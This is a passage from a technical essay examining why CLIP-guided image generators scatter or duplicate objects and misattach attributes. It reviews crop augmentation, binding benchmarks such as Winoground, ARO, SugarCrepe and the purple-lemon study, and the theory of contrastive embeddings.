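Crowson and colleagues tested the penalty on latent size with four prompts, including "a forest rendered in the Unreal Engine" and a watercolor of the universal library. The pictures had finer detail with the penalty and tended to look muddled without it. They also compared the penalty with codebook sampling, their earlier method, which adjusted the probability of each codebook entry at each position. That method was slower and could not use the penalty, because it settled on particular entries before the penalty took effect. All four prompts describe broad scenes, in which a duplicated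 tree or building is not clearly a mistake. The test supports the claim about muddled texture but gives little evidence about broken or repeated objects.

### Crops and scattered objects

The random crops are the part of the augmentation most likely to cause a fault of their own. *The cutouts* (Sloan, 2021) relays Mario Klingemann's explanation that CLIP accepts only small images, and that crops of different sizes let it work on the whole picture and its details at the same time. However, the programs compare every crop with the whole prompt, even one that covers only a corner of the picture.

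A simple model shows what this rewards. It is a derivation and not a measurement. Suppose a prompt names two concepts, a giraffe and a cake, with embeddings **a** and **b** that have length 1 and are at right angles. Let the embedding of the prompt be their sum, scaled back to length 1, and treat images in the same way. A crop that shows both things then has a score of 1. A crop that shows only the giraffe has the score

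$$\mathbf a\cdot\frac{\mathbf a+\mathbf b}{\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.707$$

If a share *p* of the crops shows both things and the others show one, the average score is

$$\bar S=p+(1-p)\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.707+0.293\,p$$

In a coherent scene with the giraffe on one side and the cake on the other, perhaps half the crops show both, so the image scores 0.854. A patchwork with bits of giraffe and cake in every crop scores 1. Scattering both concepts across the frame therefore raises the score.

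The figure of one half is close to what the original VQGAN method would produce with its square crops of 224 to 512 pixels. Suppose the giraffe and the cake are centered at middle height, a quarter and three quarters of the way across the picture, and an object counts as present if its center is in the crop. About 62 percent of the crops show both objects and nearly all the others show one, so the average is about 0.87. With the script's default method, which always includes nearly the whole picture, *p* is close to 1 and the patchwork has almost no advantage.

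The same problem can affect an image of a single subject. A crop of empty sea matches "a sailboat" less well than a crop with a boat in it, so adding boats to the empty parts raises the average score across crops.

This can happen even if CLIP scores every crop correctly. A crop that shows only a cake matches "a giraffe and a cake" less well than a crop that shows both, so averaging the scores in this way would favor the patchwork even with a perfect judge. Replacing CLIP with a better model would not fix the problem, because the fault would lie in how the program uses the judge.

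The model is crude because CLIP's embeddings of real scenes are not simple sums of concepts at right angles, and real scores are far below 1. CLIP might also score a small crop with half a giraffe and half a cake lower than a clear view of either. An experiment by Crowson and colleagues gives some support to using sums. They entered "a watercolor painting" and "a baseball game" as separate prompts and averaged the losses, and the picture was quite similar to the one for "a watercolor painting of a baseball game". With cosine scores, averaging over two prompts is equivalent to searching for an image that matches the sum of their embeddings. But a style and a subject combine more easily than two objects that have to appear in different places.

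Crowson and colleagues say that crops caused them no trouble, but this may be because of their prompts. A crop of a waterfall still shows a waterfall, and most crops of a city show buildings. Prompts with two separate objects would be a harder test. Their finding about affine distortions doesn't show that crops are harmless either. They describe the crops as a separate step before the other distortions, so the pictures they call unaugmented may have come from runs with crops.

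In a small test, Sloan used the same prompt, settings and random seed with 30, 20, 10 and 2 crops. He thought the pictures became fuzzier and more general as the number fell, but he wasn't sure that any of the pictures with 10 to 30 crops were better than the others. This tests how many crops a program needs, not whether crops scatter objects. The search optimizes the same average with 2 random crops as with 30, and only the amount of noise in each step differs. Testing the derivation would require changing the size of the crops.

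In the popular program Disco Diffusion, CLIP steers a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Disco Diffusion added a new cropping method on 24 December 2021, according to the changelog in htoyryla's *Basic disco diffusion with masks* (2022). The method separates overview crops, which take in the whole picture, from inner crops, which show parts of it. By default, the program uses 16 crops at a time. For the first 40 percent of the schedule, while the layout is forming, 12 are overview crops and 4 are inner crops. After that, 4 are overview crops and 12 are inner crops.

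Users found that too many inner crops, or very small ones, could make a picture less coherent and more like a mosaic. The derivation predicts this effect, and the users were working with a program that had a different kind of generator. However, their evidence is practical experience, and nobody counted objects at different crop sizes.

CLIP-CLOP, by Mirowski and colleagues, avoids the problem in another way. It can divide a collage into nine overlapping regions and score each against its own prompt, such as "sky with sun" or "trees", while a tenth score compares the whole collage with an overall prompt. A region of sky can then lack trees without lowering its own score. However, the user has to plan the layout instead of leaving CLIP to infer it from a single description.

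Crops can't be the whole explanation for repeated objects, because Murdock's and Crowson's methods also used them, yet Frans and colleagues mostly got single objects from BigGAN and VQGAN. Crops seem to cause less repetition with a generator that favors one central object than with free curves. The CLIPDraw run without augmentation can't show whether removing only the crops would have left a single sailboat, because it also removed the changes of perspective and produced nothing recognizable. A better test would keep the changes of perspective, remove the crops, and count the boats over many seeds.

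### Faults that survive augmentation

Augmentation works against patterns that depend on exact pixel values, but it can't remove an error that CLIP also makes on shifted or tinted copies of the image. The augmented score averages over those copies, so in that case the average error is about as large as the error on the original. CLIPDraw drew its many sailboats and its joggers for "Fast Food" with augmentation switched on, and FuseDream was raising the augmented score when it gave a boat a sail that looked like a dog.

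Texture survives cropping, flipping and rotation especially well. A crop of wood grain still shows wood grain, but a crop of a chair may lose the legs. Averaging over crops removes faint patterns that mean nothing to people, but it could also favor texture over whole objects. None of these experiments measured this effect, though it would fit Shane's difficulty in getting a chair instead of more wood.

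Some distortions also remove information that may be relevant to the prompt. Crowson and colleagues flip copies horizontally at random. If half the copies are flipped and the other distortions treat left and right alike, a picture and its mirror image have the same augmented score. For "a cat to the left of a dog", the score therefore doesn't favor the correct arrangement, however well CLIP distinguishes left from right. Strong color changes could similarly weaken the difference between a blue chair and a green one. CLIPDraw doesn't use flips, so flips can't explain why Frans and colleagues found it hard to move a sailboat to the other side of a drawing.

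## Tests of whether CLIP can match attributes to objects

In Shane's picture of a blue wooden chair on a dirt path, a bottle and an end table were also blue. A CLIP-guided search can correct such a mistake only if CLIP scores the corrected picture higher. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects in finished images, mostly photographs and renderings of simple objects, so no search could have caused CLIP's errors.

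The basic test uses one image and two captions that contain the same words. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives the example of an image with an orange square and a blue triangle. The captions are "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP embeds the image and both captions, and its choice is the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the image.

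Recognizing orange, blue, a square and a triangle doesn't help here, because both captions mention all four. If a judge's embeddings are only a bag of concepts, recording what is present but not which attributes belong to which objects, both captions get the same score and the judge is right half the time. Accuracy near 50 percent therefore suggests that CLIP can't tell the captions apart. Accuracy far below that would suggest that it tends to score the wrong one higher, which is worse for a search.

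Most of these tests compare captions for a fixed image, while a search compares images for a fixed caption. If CLIP scores one caption higher whatever the image shows, that bias can greatly lower its accuracy in a test, but it doesn't affect a search because the caption stays the same.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can match images to captions and captions to images. Four experts assembled its 400 examples by hand, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, a lightbulb surrounds some plants in one image, and plants surround a lightbulb in the other.

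The text score is the percentage of examples in which a model picks the right caption for both images. The image score is the percentage in which it picks the right image for both captions. With *S*(*I*, *C*) for the score of an image and a caption, the image score requires

$$S(I_1,C_1)>S(I_2,C_1)\quad\text{and}\quad S(I_2,C_2)>S(I_1,C_2)$$

The group score requires all four comparisons to be right.

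| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

The image score is closest to what a search does, and CLIP's is well below chance. A text encoder that ignored word order would give both captions the same embedding, so the same image would score higher for both and the image score would be zero. CLIP's 10.5 percent is nearer to that than to chance, so it doesn't mean that CLIP usually preferred the wrong image. Its image score was zero on examples whose two images came from the same photo series, with similar people and backgrounds. A search with such a judge would tend to produce much the same picture from either caption.

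Winoground also tests other skills. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5 percent of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual text. Some examples are easy. CLIP's text score was 81 percent on 26 examples that mostly have very short captions and often change a word's part of speech, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire". On the examples that swap only objects, its image score was 7.8 percent. Because its 400 examples vary so much, Winoground is better evidence of a general weakness in CLIP than of how often CLIP attaches a color to the wrong object.

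### Captions that give the answer away

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). It has 28,748 tests that swap the attributes of two objects, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Another 23,937 tests swap the objects in a relation, so that a dog behind a tree becomes a tree behind a dog. Each of these tests shows the part of a photograph that contains both objects, with one right and one wrong caption.

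CLIP chose the right caption in 62 percent of the attribute tests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It averaged 56 percent on spatial relations and 61 percent on verbs. BLIP, a model that can process an image and a text together, scored 88 percent on attributes, so the photographs contained enough information for a much higher score than CLIP's.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked whether matching photographs to captions, which is what CLIP is trained to do, requires binding. They shuffled the words in every caption, or cut every photograph into nine patches and rearranged them. Most of the models they tested still found the right match nearly as often. The rearranged photographs are especially relevant to the pictures of 2021 because their scattered parts resemble those of Shane's giraffe. But most of the competing captions described entirely different scenes, so the experiment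 shows that a scrambled scene can still outscore unrelated ones, but not that it scores as high as the intact photograph.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can often choose the right caption in some of these benchmarks without seeing the image. A caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" is wrong for practically every photograph, so a model can reject it from the text alone. The paper tested two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a sentence is and another that checks its grammar. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, the better of the two beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

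If anything, the flaw makes CLIP's own results on ARO look worse, since implausible wording is an extra clue that a caption is wrong. The flaw matters more for claims that training has taught a model to bind attributes to objects. When Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP to reject captions with swapped words, it mostly learned to recognize badly made captions. Its accuracy on swaps made by the older methods rose from 72 to 94 percent. On the team's own swaps, which lack the clues, it rose only from 63 to 76 percent, and ordinary training on the same photographs was enough to reach 71 percent.

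To remove the clues, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions. People then discarded any that happened to be true of the photograph. For each remaining pair, Hsieh and colleagues computed how much the two captions differed in plausibility and grammar. They dropped pairs until each difference in favor of the right caption was as common as an equal difference in favor of the wrong one. After that, the text-only models scored about 50 percent.

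The resulting benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 tests of seven kinds. The table compares ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP in the best-known VQGAN programs, with ViT-bigG-14, which has about 17 times as many parameters. Other researchers trained ViT-bigG-14 on two billion pairs.

| Change that makes the caption wrong | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-bigG-14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different object | 90.9 | 96.7 | 100 |
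| A different attribute | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| A different relation | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| An added object | 77.2 | 92.2 | 99 |
| An added attribute | 68.8 | 84.5 | 99 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4 | 62.2 | 99 |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |

CLIP is good at detecting when a caption names the wrong object but poor at detecting when two things in it have been swapped, though its 64 percent accuracy on 666 attribute-swap tests is clearly better than guessing. If the same holds when CLIP compares images, a search guided by it is strongly rewarded for putting a chair and something blue into the picture, but only weakly for making the chair blue. The larger model was much better at detecting additions, but hardly any better at detecting swapped objects.

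### Cubes, spheres and cylinders

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on rendered images of plain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, because photographs contain many things besides the objects in the caption. CLIP had to choose the right label from five, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. When the image had only one object, CLIP was right more than 92 percent of the time.

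Lewis and colleagues then put two objects in each picture. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the right label might be "red cube", and the wrong ones would include "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two labels drawn at random. CLIP's accuracy on three sets of pictures was 27.0, 7.2 and 31.4 percent.

A judge that recognized every color and shape but not which belonged together could usually rule out the two random labels, then choose among the other three and be right about a third of the time. Two of the results are close to one third. The errors also fit this pattern, since CLIP got both the color and the shape wrong in only 1.5 percent of them. The 7.2 percent result comes from a set in which the right label was always "brown cube" or "green cylinder", so CLIP may have given those labels low scores regardless of the picture.

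In one test of position, a cylinder always stood in front of a cube, and CLIP never chose the right label. Its choice always named the right objects but reversed their arrangement. Half of its errors swapped the objects and half reversed the relation. A fixed preference for one label, such as "cube in front of cylinder", would explain this split. That label swaps the objects when the right label is "cylinder in front of cube" and reverses the relation when the right label is "cube behind cylinder". If that is what happened, the score of zero reflects a preference for certain wording and is not evidence that a CLIP-guided search would place the objects the wrong way round.

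Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, gave CLIP an image of a red square and a green circle, along with the text "a green square". They computed which regions contributed most to the score and found that both the square and the circle did. This suggests that partial matches from separate objects can add up in CLIP's score. However, the experiment used a single image, and they did not compare its score with that of an image of a green square.

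### The purple lemon

The clearest evidence that CLIP can score wrong matches higher than right ones, rather than just fail to distinguish them, comes from Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*. They placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, in 494 combinations, and completed the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with each of five colors. They took the color with the highest score as CLIP's answer.

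CLIP identified an object's color correctly 93 percent of the time when the object was alone in the picture. With two objects, its accuracy fell to 1.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing, and it chose the other object's color 93.2 percent of the time. For example, it labeled a lemon purple when the lemon was beside an eggplant.

Yamada and colleagues attribute this to how much of the image the words cover. "Lemon" already suggests yellow, so the word "yellow" adds little. "Purple" accounts for part of the eggplant, which the sentence otherwise leaves out, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" even though it is false.

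This explanation predicts that the preference should disappear when objects don't have their usual colors. With a red lemon and a green eggplant, for example, neither object's name explains its color. Yamada and colleagues made such pictures with Stable Diffusion and removed the bad ones by hand. CLIP named the right color 43.6 percent of the time and the other object's color 51.7 percent. It still recognized which colors were present, but chose between them almost at random.

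Besides fruit, the effect occurred with parts of objects, such as a camera's lens or a cat's tail. It also occurred in nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of different sizes. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on color questions about ordinary photographs and attributed about half to the same bias.

The preference depends on the caption leaving something out. "An orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" each cover both objects, so neither has an advantage in coverage. CLIP performs close to chance on tests of this kind.

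A search also reverses the comparison, because it compares different pictures against one prompt. For the prompt "a purple lemon", it would compare a picture of a purple lemon with one of a yellow lemon next to an eggplant. Yamada and colleagues show that CLIP matches the second picture to "purple lemon" more strongly than to "yellow lemon", but they did not compare it with a picture of a purple lemon. If the two pictures scored about the same, adding an eggplant would work as well as coloring the lemon. That would help explain the beetles in Shane's picture of a chair in beetle kill pine, since they match a word in the prompt without changing the chair.

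### Information that the score does not use

Koishigarina and colleagues found that, despite these failures, CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which color belongs to which object. They used rendered shapes (the CLEVR dataset) and two sets of rendered animals, one of which removed a link between an animal's position and its color or texture. They first repeated the test with two captions and got accuracies close to chance.

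Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in an embedding by a weight and add up the results. One probe was trained to predict the color of the cube from an image's embedding, another the color of the sphere, and so on. The probes never trained on the combinations of object and attribute in the final test, so they couldn't have memorized them. The researchers trained separate probes for text embeddings.

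| Pictures | Choosing between two captions | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on text embeddings | Two captions, after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes (CLEVR) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Animals (PUG:SPAR) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Animals, position link removed (PUG:SPARE) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Guessing would give the probes an accuracy of 0.25 on the first set of animals and about 0.12 on the other two. Encoders trained only to detect which attributes are present provide a better baseline, because probes can extract a surprising amount from embeddings that were never meant to record binding. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained such encoders, probes reached 0.66 on images and 0.85 on text. Probes on CLIP's embeddings scored higher on both, but their advantage on images shrinks in crowded scenes, where their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects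 to about 0.6 with many.

Both embeddings can contain this information without its affecting the score, because the cosine compares matching entries. Suppose, in a simplified example with four numbers per embedding, that text embeddings record the binding in the third number and image embeddings record it in the fourth:

| | Orange square, blue triangle | Blue square, orange triangle |
|---|---|---|
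| Text | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, −1, 0) |
| Image | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0, −1) |

A probe could identify the right arrangement from either embedding by checking the sign of one number. But when the cosine is computed, the third number of the text embedding is always multiplied by a zero in the image embedding, and the fourth number of the image embedding by a zero in the text embedding. All four pairings of text and image therefore have the same cosine, 4/6 or about 0.67.

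Moving the third number of each text embedding to the fourth place changes the text for the orange square to (2, 1, 0, 1). Its cosine with the correct image rises to 5/6, and its cosine with the swapped image falls to 3/6. The move adds no information to the embeddings, but the score now depends on which attribute goes with which object.

Koishigarina and colleagues did something similar with real embeddings. They kept CLIP fixed and trained a matrix **A** that changes the text embedding *u* before it is compared with the image embedding *v*, so the score becomes *v* · **A***u*. The training included swapped captions as wrong answers, and accuracy on new combinations rose to between 0.94 and 0.97. The probes' weights support the explanation. The weights for images and text pointed in rather different directions before the change, with cosines between 0.09 and 0.20, and the cosines rose to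 between 0.65 and 0.78 afterward.

The improvement on real photographs was smaller. A matrix trained on COCO photographs raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 0.62 to 0.74, and one trained on a different collection raised it to 0.68. Performance on ordinary classification of single objects fell slightly.

The 2021 programs used only the similarity between the two embeddings. In the original four-number example, the text for the orange square has the same cosine with the right image as with the swapped one. The score can't steer a search toward the right image, even though the image encoder distinguishes the two. The embeddings contain information about which object is blue, but the score makes little use of it, so it is misleading to say that CLIP "doesn't know."

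### Newer judges

More recent models that compare separate embeddings still have this weakness. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested 20 models from the CLIP family and from SigLIP, a newer family of the same general design. They tested colors and positions, using pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and checked automatically. SigLIP models did better than CLIP models, but all had trouble with binding.

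Besides swaps, the *Auto-Comp* tests include wrong captions that repeat a color or shape. For a red cube and a blue sphere, these might describe two red objects or two cubes. With two objects and two colors there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, of which 15 are wrong. The models were very susceptible to the repetitive ones. This may be related to how often the early pictures repeated their subject, but a high score for a repetitive caption doesn't show that a repetitive image would score high for a normal caption.

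In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) found the same order of difficulty across 14 models and 66,598 decisions on SugarCrepe, with swaps the hardest. In one set of tests about objects and relations, *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy on a whole description with accuracy on its parts. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored 28.8 percent on the whole and 41.3 percent on the parts. The newer SigLIP 2 scored lower on both, at 18.9 and 33.7 percent.

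Models that process the image and text together do much better. On Yamada and colleagues' pictures of two fruits or vegetables, OFA, a model trained only to predict each piece of its output from the pieces before it, named the right color 85.5 percent of the time and the other object's color 7.8 percent of the time. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compared a SigLIP model with GPT-4.1, an April 2025 general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. On Winoground, SigLIP had a group score of 10.25 and GPT-4.1 had 69.75. On ColorSwap, a benchmark of swapped colors, the scores were 30.3 and 91.1.

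Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. Their alternative asks only whether the right pairing has a higher total score than the wrong one:

$$S(I_1,C_1)+S(I_2,C_2)>S(I_1,C_2)+S(I_2,C_1)$$

By this measure, SigLIP got 67 percent on Winoground and 88 percent on ColorSwap, while GPT-4.1 got 91 and 97 percent. SigLIP's improvement on Winoground partly reflects the higher score from guessing, which is now 50 percent instead of 16.7. Still, its 88 percent on ColorSwap shows that its scores contain information about binding.

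However, that information may not help a search. Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while the second image scores 0.25 with its own caption and 0.23 with the other. The right pairing has the higher total, 0.55 against 0.52, so the new measure counts this as a success. But a search for the second caption would favor the wrong image, which scores 0.29 against the correct image's 0.25. The new measure cancels out any advantage that one image has with both captions, whereas a search can exploit it. Winoground's stricter image score is therefore more relevant to judging images during a search.

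Question-answering models can also check one attribute at a time. Sbrolli and colleagues asked Gemma 3 questions such as "What color is the monitor?" about their generated pictures, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts more than 94 percent of the time. Because the question names the object, a blue bottle elsewhere in the picture is less likely to count as evidence of a blue monitor. High accuracy on finished pictures doesn't guarantee that these models stay accurate when a search optimizes against them.

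### From fixed images to images found by search

A test with swapped attributes compares the right combination with only one wrong combination, but a search can reach any image its generator can make. For "an orange square and a blue triangle", it could produce a dozen small orange squares and blue triangles, or orange and blue texture with a few corners. A judge could score the right picture above the swapped one every time and still score one of these images above both.

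Accuracy also measures how often the right answer scores higher, but not by how much. If the correct picture scores 0.31 and the one with swapped colors scores 0.30, the test counts the answer as correct. If a richer texture can add 0.05 to either picture, the search gains five times as much from the texture as from correcting the colors. Correcting the colors might also require intermediate pictures with muddy, half-changed objects that score lower than the mistake, and gradient ascent tends to avoid these.

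Unlike the photographs in ARO and SugarCrepe, images from a CLIP-guided search are also selected for high CLIP scores. As with the Dream Fields objects, those scores may be specific to the model that guided the search, so CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these images.

CLIP's weakness at binding does not prove that CLIP caused the mismatched attributes in a particular picture. BigGAN may have been unable to draw the right combination, and random horizontal flips can erase the difference between left and right before CLIP receives the image. One test would be to recolor the bottle and the end table in Shane's picture by hand, then score both versions with the CLIP model and augmentations of the original run. If the corrected picture scored clearly higher, the error came from the generator or the search. If the scores were about equal, CLIP's score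 did not push the search toward the correct colors, and if the original scored higher, CLIP's score favored the wrong ones.

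## Why scattered or swapped parts can score as well as a correct picture

CLIP is good at detecting what a picture contains but poor at detecting which attribute belongs to which object. This is largely because of its training, where detecting a few concepts is usually enough to pick the right caption out of a random batch. For a photograph of a red car and a blue dog, knowing which one is red would help only if the batch also contained a caption such as "a blue car and a red dog". Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore argue that contrastive training does little to make a model learn how things are arranged.

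### How little the loss rewards binding

Two judges can both score unrelated captions far below the right one, even if one binds attributes to objects and the other records only which concepts are present. If no caption in the batch swaps the attributes between objects, both judges give the right caption nearly all the weight, so their losses are near zero. If the batch includes one swapped caption, the second judge splits the weight evenly between it and the right one, and its loss on that image is log 2, or about 0.69.

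Lo turned this into a bound, using a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. Let π be the chance that training deliberately supplies a swapped caption and π′ the chance that a random caption happens to contain the same concepts as the right one. For any judge *S*, let *S̄* be the version that gives all captions with the same concepts their average score. Then

$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\le(\pi+\pi')\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

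Here Δ is the right caption's smallest lead over captions with other concepts, and *R* is the largest difference between captions with the same concepts. The last term is tiny for a judge that separates different scenes well. If one wrong caption in a million has the same concepts, ignoring binding raises the judge's loss by only about 0.0000007. Lo also proved that exactly reversing a judge's binding raises its loss by only about π times the average lead of right captions over swapped ones. The loss therefore barely penalizes a judge that favors the wrong arrangement.

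CLIP's large batches make the incentive to learn binding stronger than this bound suggests, because each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions instead of one. At the same hypothetical rate of one in a million, about 3 percent of images would be compared with a wrong caption that has the same concepts. Ignoring binding would then raise the average loss by about 0.02, which is small but no longer negligible.

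Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, proved a related result for unlimited training data. If some text encoder reaches the optimum of the training objective, another also reaches it while giving a caption and its swapped version the same embedding. The same holds for captions with a replaced or added concept. Such proofs show that the objective permits these encoders, but not that training produces them. The objective also permits a CLIP that fails to detect replaced objects, yet the real CLIP detects about 91 percent of them on SugarCrepe.

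If the lack of competing captions were the whole problem, adding such captions should solve it. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested this by training small CLIP models from scratch on pictures of handwritten digits with different colors, sizes, rotations and other attributes. To make the data realistic, they annotated 100 images from a web collection and matched four properties of that sample, such as how many objects the captions mention. They then measured how often each model scored the true caption above one with an attribute swapped between two digits. A model that guessed would be right 50 percent of the time.

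| Training | Color | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data, batches of 16 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Realistic data, batches of 256, larger embedding | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |
| Realistic data, swapped captions as wrong answers | 77.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Improved data, batches of 16 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Improved data, batches of 256, larger embedding | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

In the improved data, every image shows two equally prominent digits, and every caption describes both, with an average of 3.5 attributes each. These changes helped more than swapped captions did. This fits the argument about the loss, because a caption that describes only the main object has no second object to swap attributes with. Gurung and colleagues found a clearly prominent object in more than 90 percent of the web images they annotated. Binding also got worse when captions listed more than about 3.5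 attributes per object, probably because a long list of concepts identifies the image without binding. The experiment used simple digits and tiny models, so it doesn't show how much each property matters for CLIP itself.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Training that rarely rewards binding could still leave many kinds of embedding. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied the kind that CLIP has. They define binding through two abilities. A judge has concept recognition if, in every scene and for every type of concept, such as color, each value that is present scores higher than each value that is absent:

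$$\min_{v\,\in\,V_i(x)}S(x,v)>\max_{v'\,\notin\,V_i(x)}S(x,v')$$

where *V*ᵢ(*x*) is the set of values of concept type *i* in the image *x*. A judge has object recognition if each object that is present scores higher than each combination that is absent:

$$\min_{o\,\in\,O(x)}S(x,o)>\max_{o'\,\notin\,O(x)}S(x,o')$$

where *O*(*x*) is the set of objects in the image. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, concept recognition requires "red" and "blue" to score above "green". Object recognition requires "red cube" and "blue sphere" to score above "blue cube" and "red sphere". Binding means having both abilities.

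Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then added the vectors of two objects and compared the sum with the embedding of a scene that contains both. They did the same with vectors for single concepts, such as a color or a species. The table shows R², the share of the variation between embeddings that the sums reproduce. The second number in each cell comes from estimates that also depend on an object's position.

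| Encoder | Sums of objects | Sums of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Text, untrained | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| Text, CLIP | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Images, untrained | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |
| Images, CLIP | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |

CLIP's embeddings of scenes are thus close to sums of object embeddings, although untrained networks already show part of this structure. Such a sum can still record which attributes belong to which object, because the vector for "red cube" may contain something that the vectors for "red" and "cube" don't. Uselis and colleagues found such a component by subtracting the vectors for individual concepts, such as "red" and "cube", from CLIP's embeddings. For text, a linear probe's accuracy then fell from 100 to 6 percent at identifying concepts, but only from 100 to 99 percent at identifying objects. For images, its accuracy at identifying objects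 fell from 96 to 85 percent.

This component follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its concepts, then tested them on combinations the networks had not seen. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but the best accuracy for whole objects was 17 percent for images and 21 percent for text. Two other kinds of predictor did no better. CLIP seems to represent each combination in its own way, so knowing its vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere doesn't help much to predict its vector for a blue cube. The researchers suggest that this keeps the image and text encoders from agreeing on new combinations. They infer this from how hard the embeddings are to predict and did not test it by changing CLIP.

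A model with two separate encoders can learn to bind attributes to the right objects. Uselis and colleagues trained such models from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects and tested them only on objects that had not appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them to bind reliably. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30 to 40 percent. However, the training included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers, which CLIP's training rarely did, so the result shows that the design permits binding but doesn't show that more ordinary captions would have taught it to CLIP.

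Products described the embeddings of the successful models better than sums did. A toy example with single numbers shows why. Suppose red and cube are 1, and blue and sphere are −1. Adding all four numbers gives 0 both for a red cube and a blue sphere and for a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying each color by its shape before adding gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for the first pair and (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2 for the second.

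### Why swapped colors can tie

Write **r**, **b**, **c** and **s** for the vectors of red, blue, cube and sphere. If embeddings were pure sums of concepts, the two arrangements would have the embeddings

$$\mathbf r+\mathbf c+\mathbf b+\mathbf s\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf b+\mathbf c+\mathbf r+\mathbf s$$

which are equal. If this held for text, the search would have the same target for both prompts. If it held for images, both pictures would get the same score with any prompt. Either way, a search for a red cube and a blue sphere that had arrived at a blue cube and a red sphere would gain nothing by exchanging the colors, and the gradient would not push it to do so.

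The table supports this assumption better for text than for images. For images, sums of concepts reproduce only 30 percent of the variation unless the estimates depend on position. Estimates that do depend on it don't guarantee a tie, because a sum that records red on the left and blue on the right can change when the colors trade places. But image embeddings can differ without the difference affecting the score. For a prompt with the embedding *u*, scaled to length 1 like the image embeddings,

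$$S(\text{right})-S(\text{swapped})=u\cdot(v_{\text{right}}-v_{\text{swapped}})$$

so the difference between the two image embeddings matters only as far as it points along *u*. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the image and text encoders record binding in rather different directions, which would make this product small.

In Lo's measurements of CLIP ViT-B/32, the embeddings of two captions with swapped colors were 0.237 apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The two prompts therefore give a search almost the same target. The small difference between them fits CLIP's accuracy on swapped captions, which is modestly better than guessing on some benchmarks.

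*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) presents a similar tie as a limit on what CLIP's embedding space can represent. Its derivation assumes that an attribute shifts an object's embedding slightly and that the attribute's text embedding is equally close to both objects. The shifts then add up to the same total whichever object has which attribute. Lo showed that some embeddings do distinguish the arrangements, and that 512 numbers are enough for scenes of up to 256 objects. The tie therefore results from adding concepts, not from comparing embeddings by cosine.

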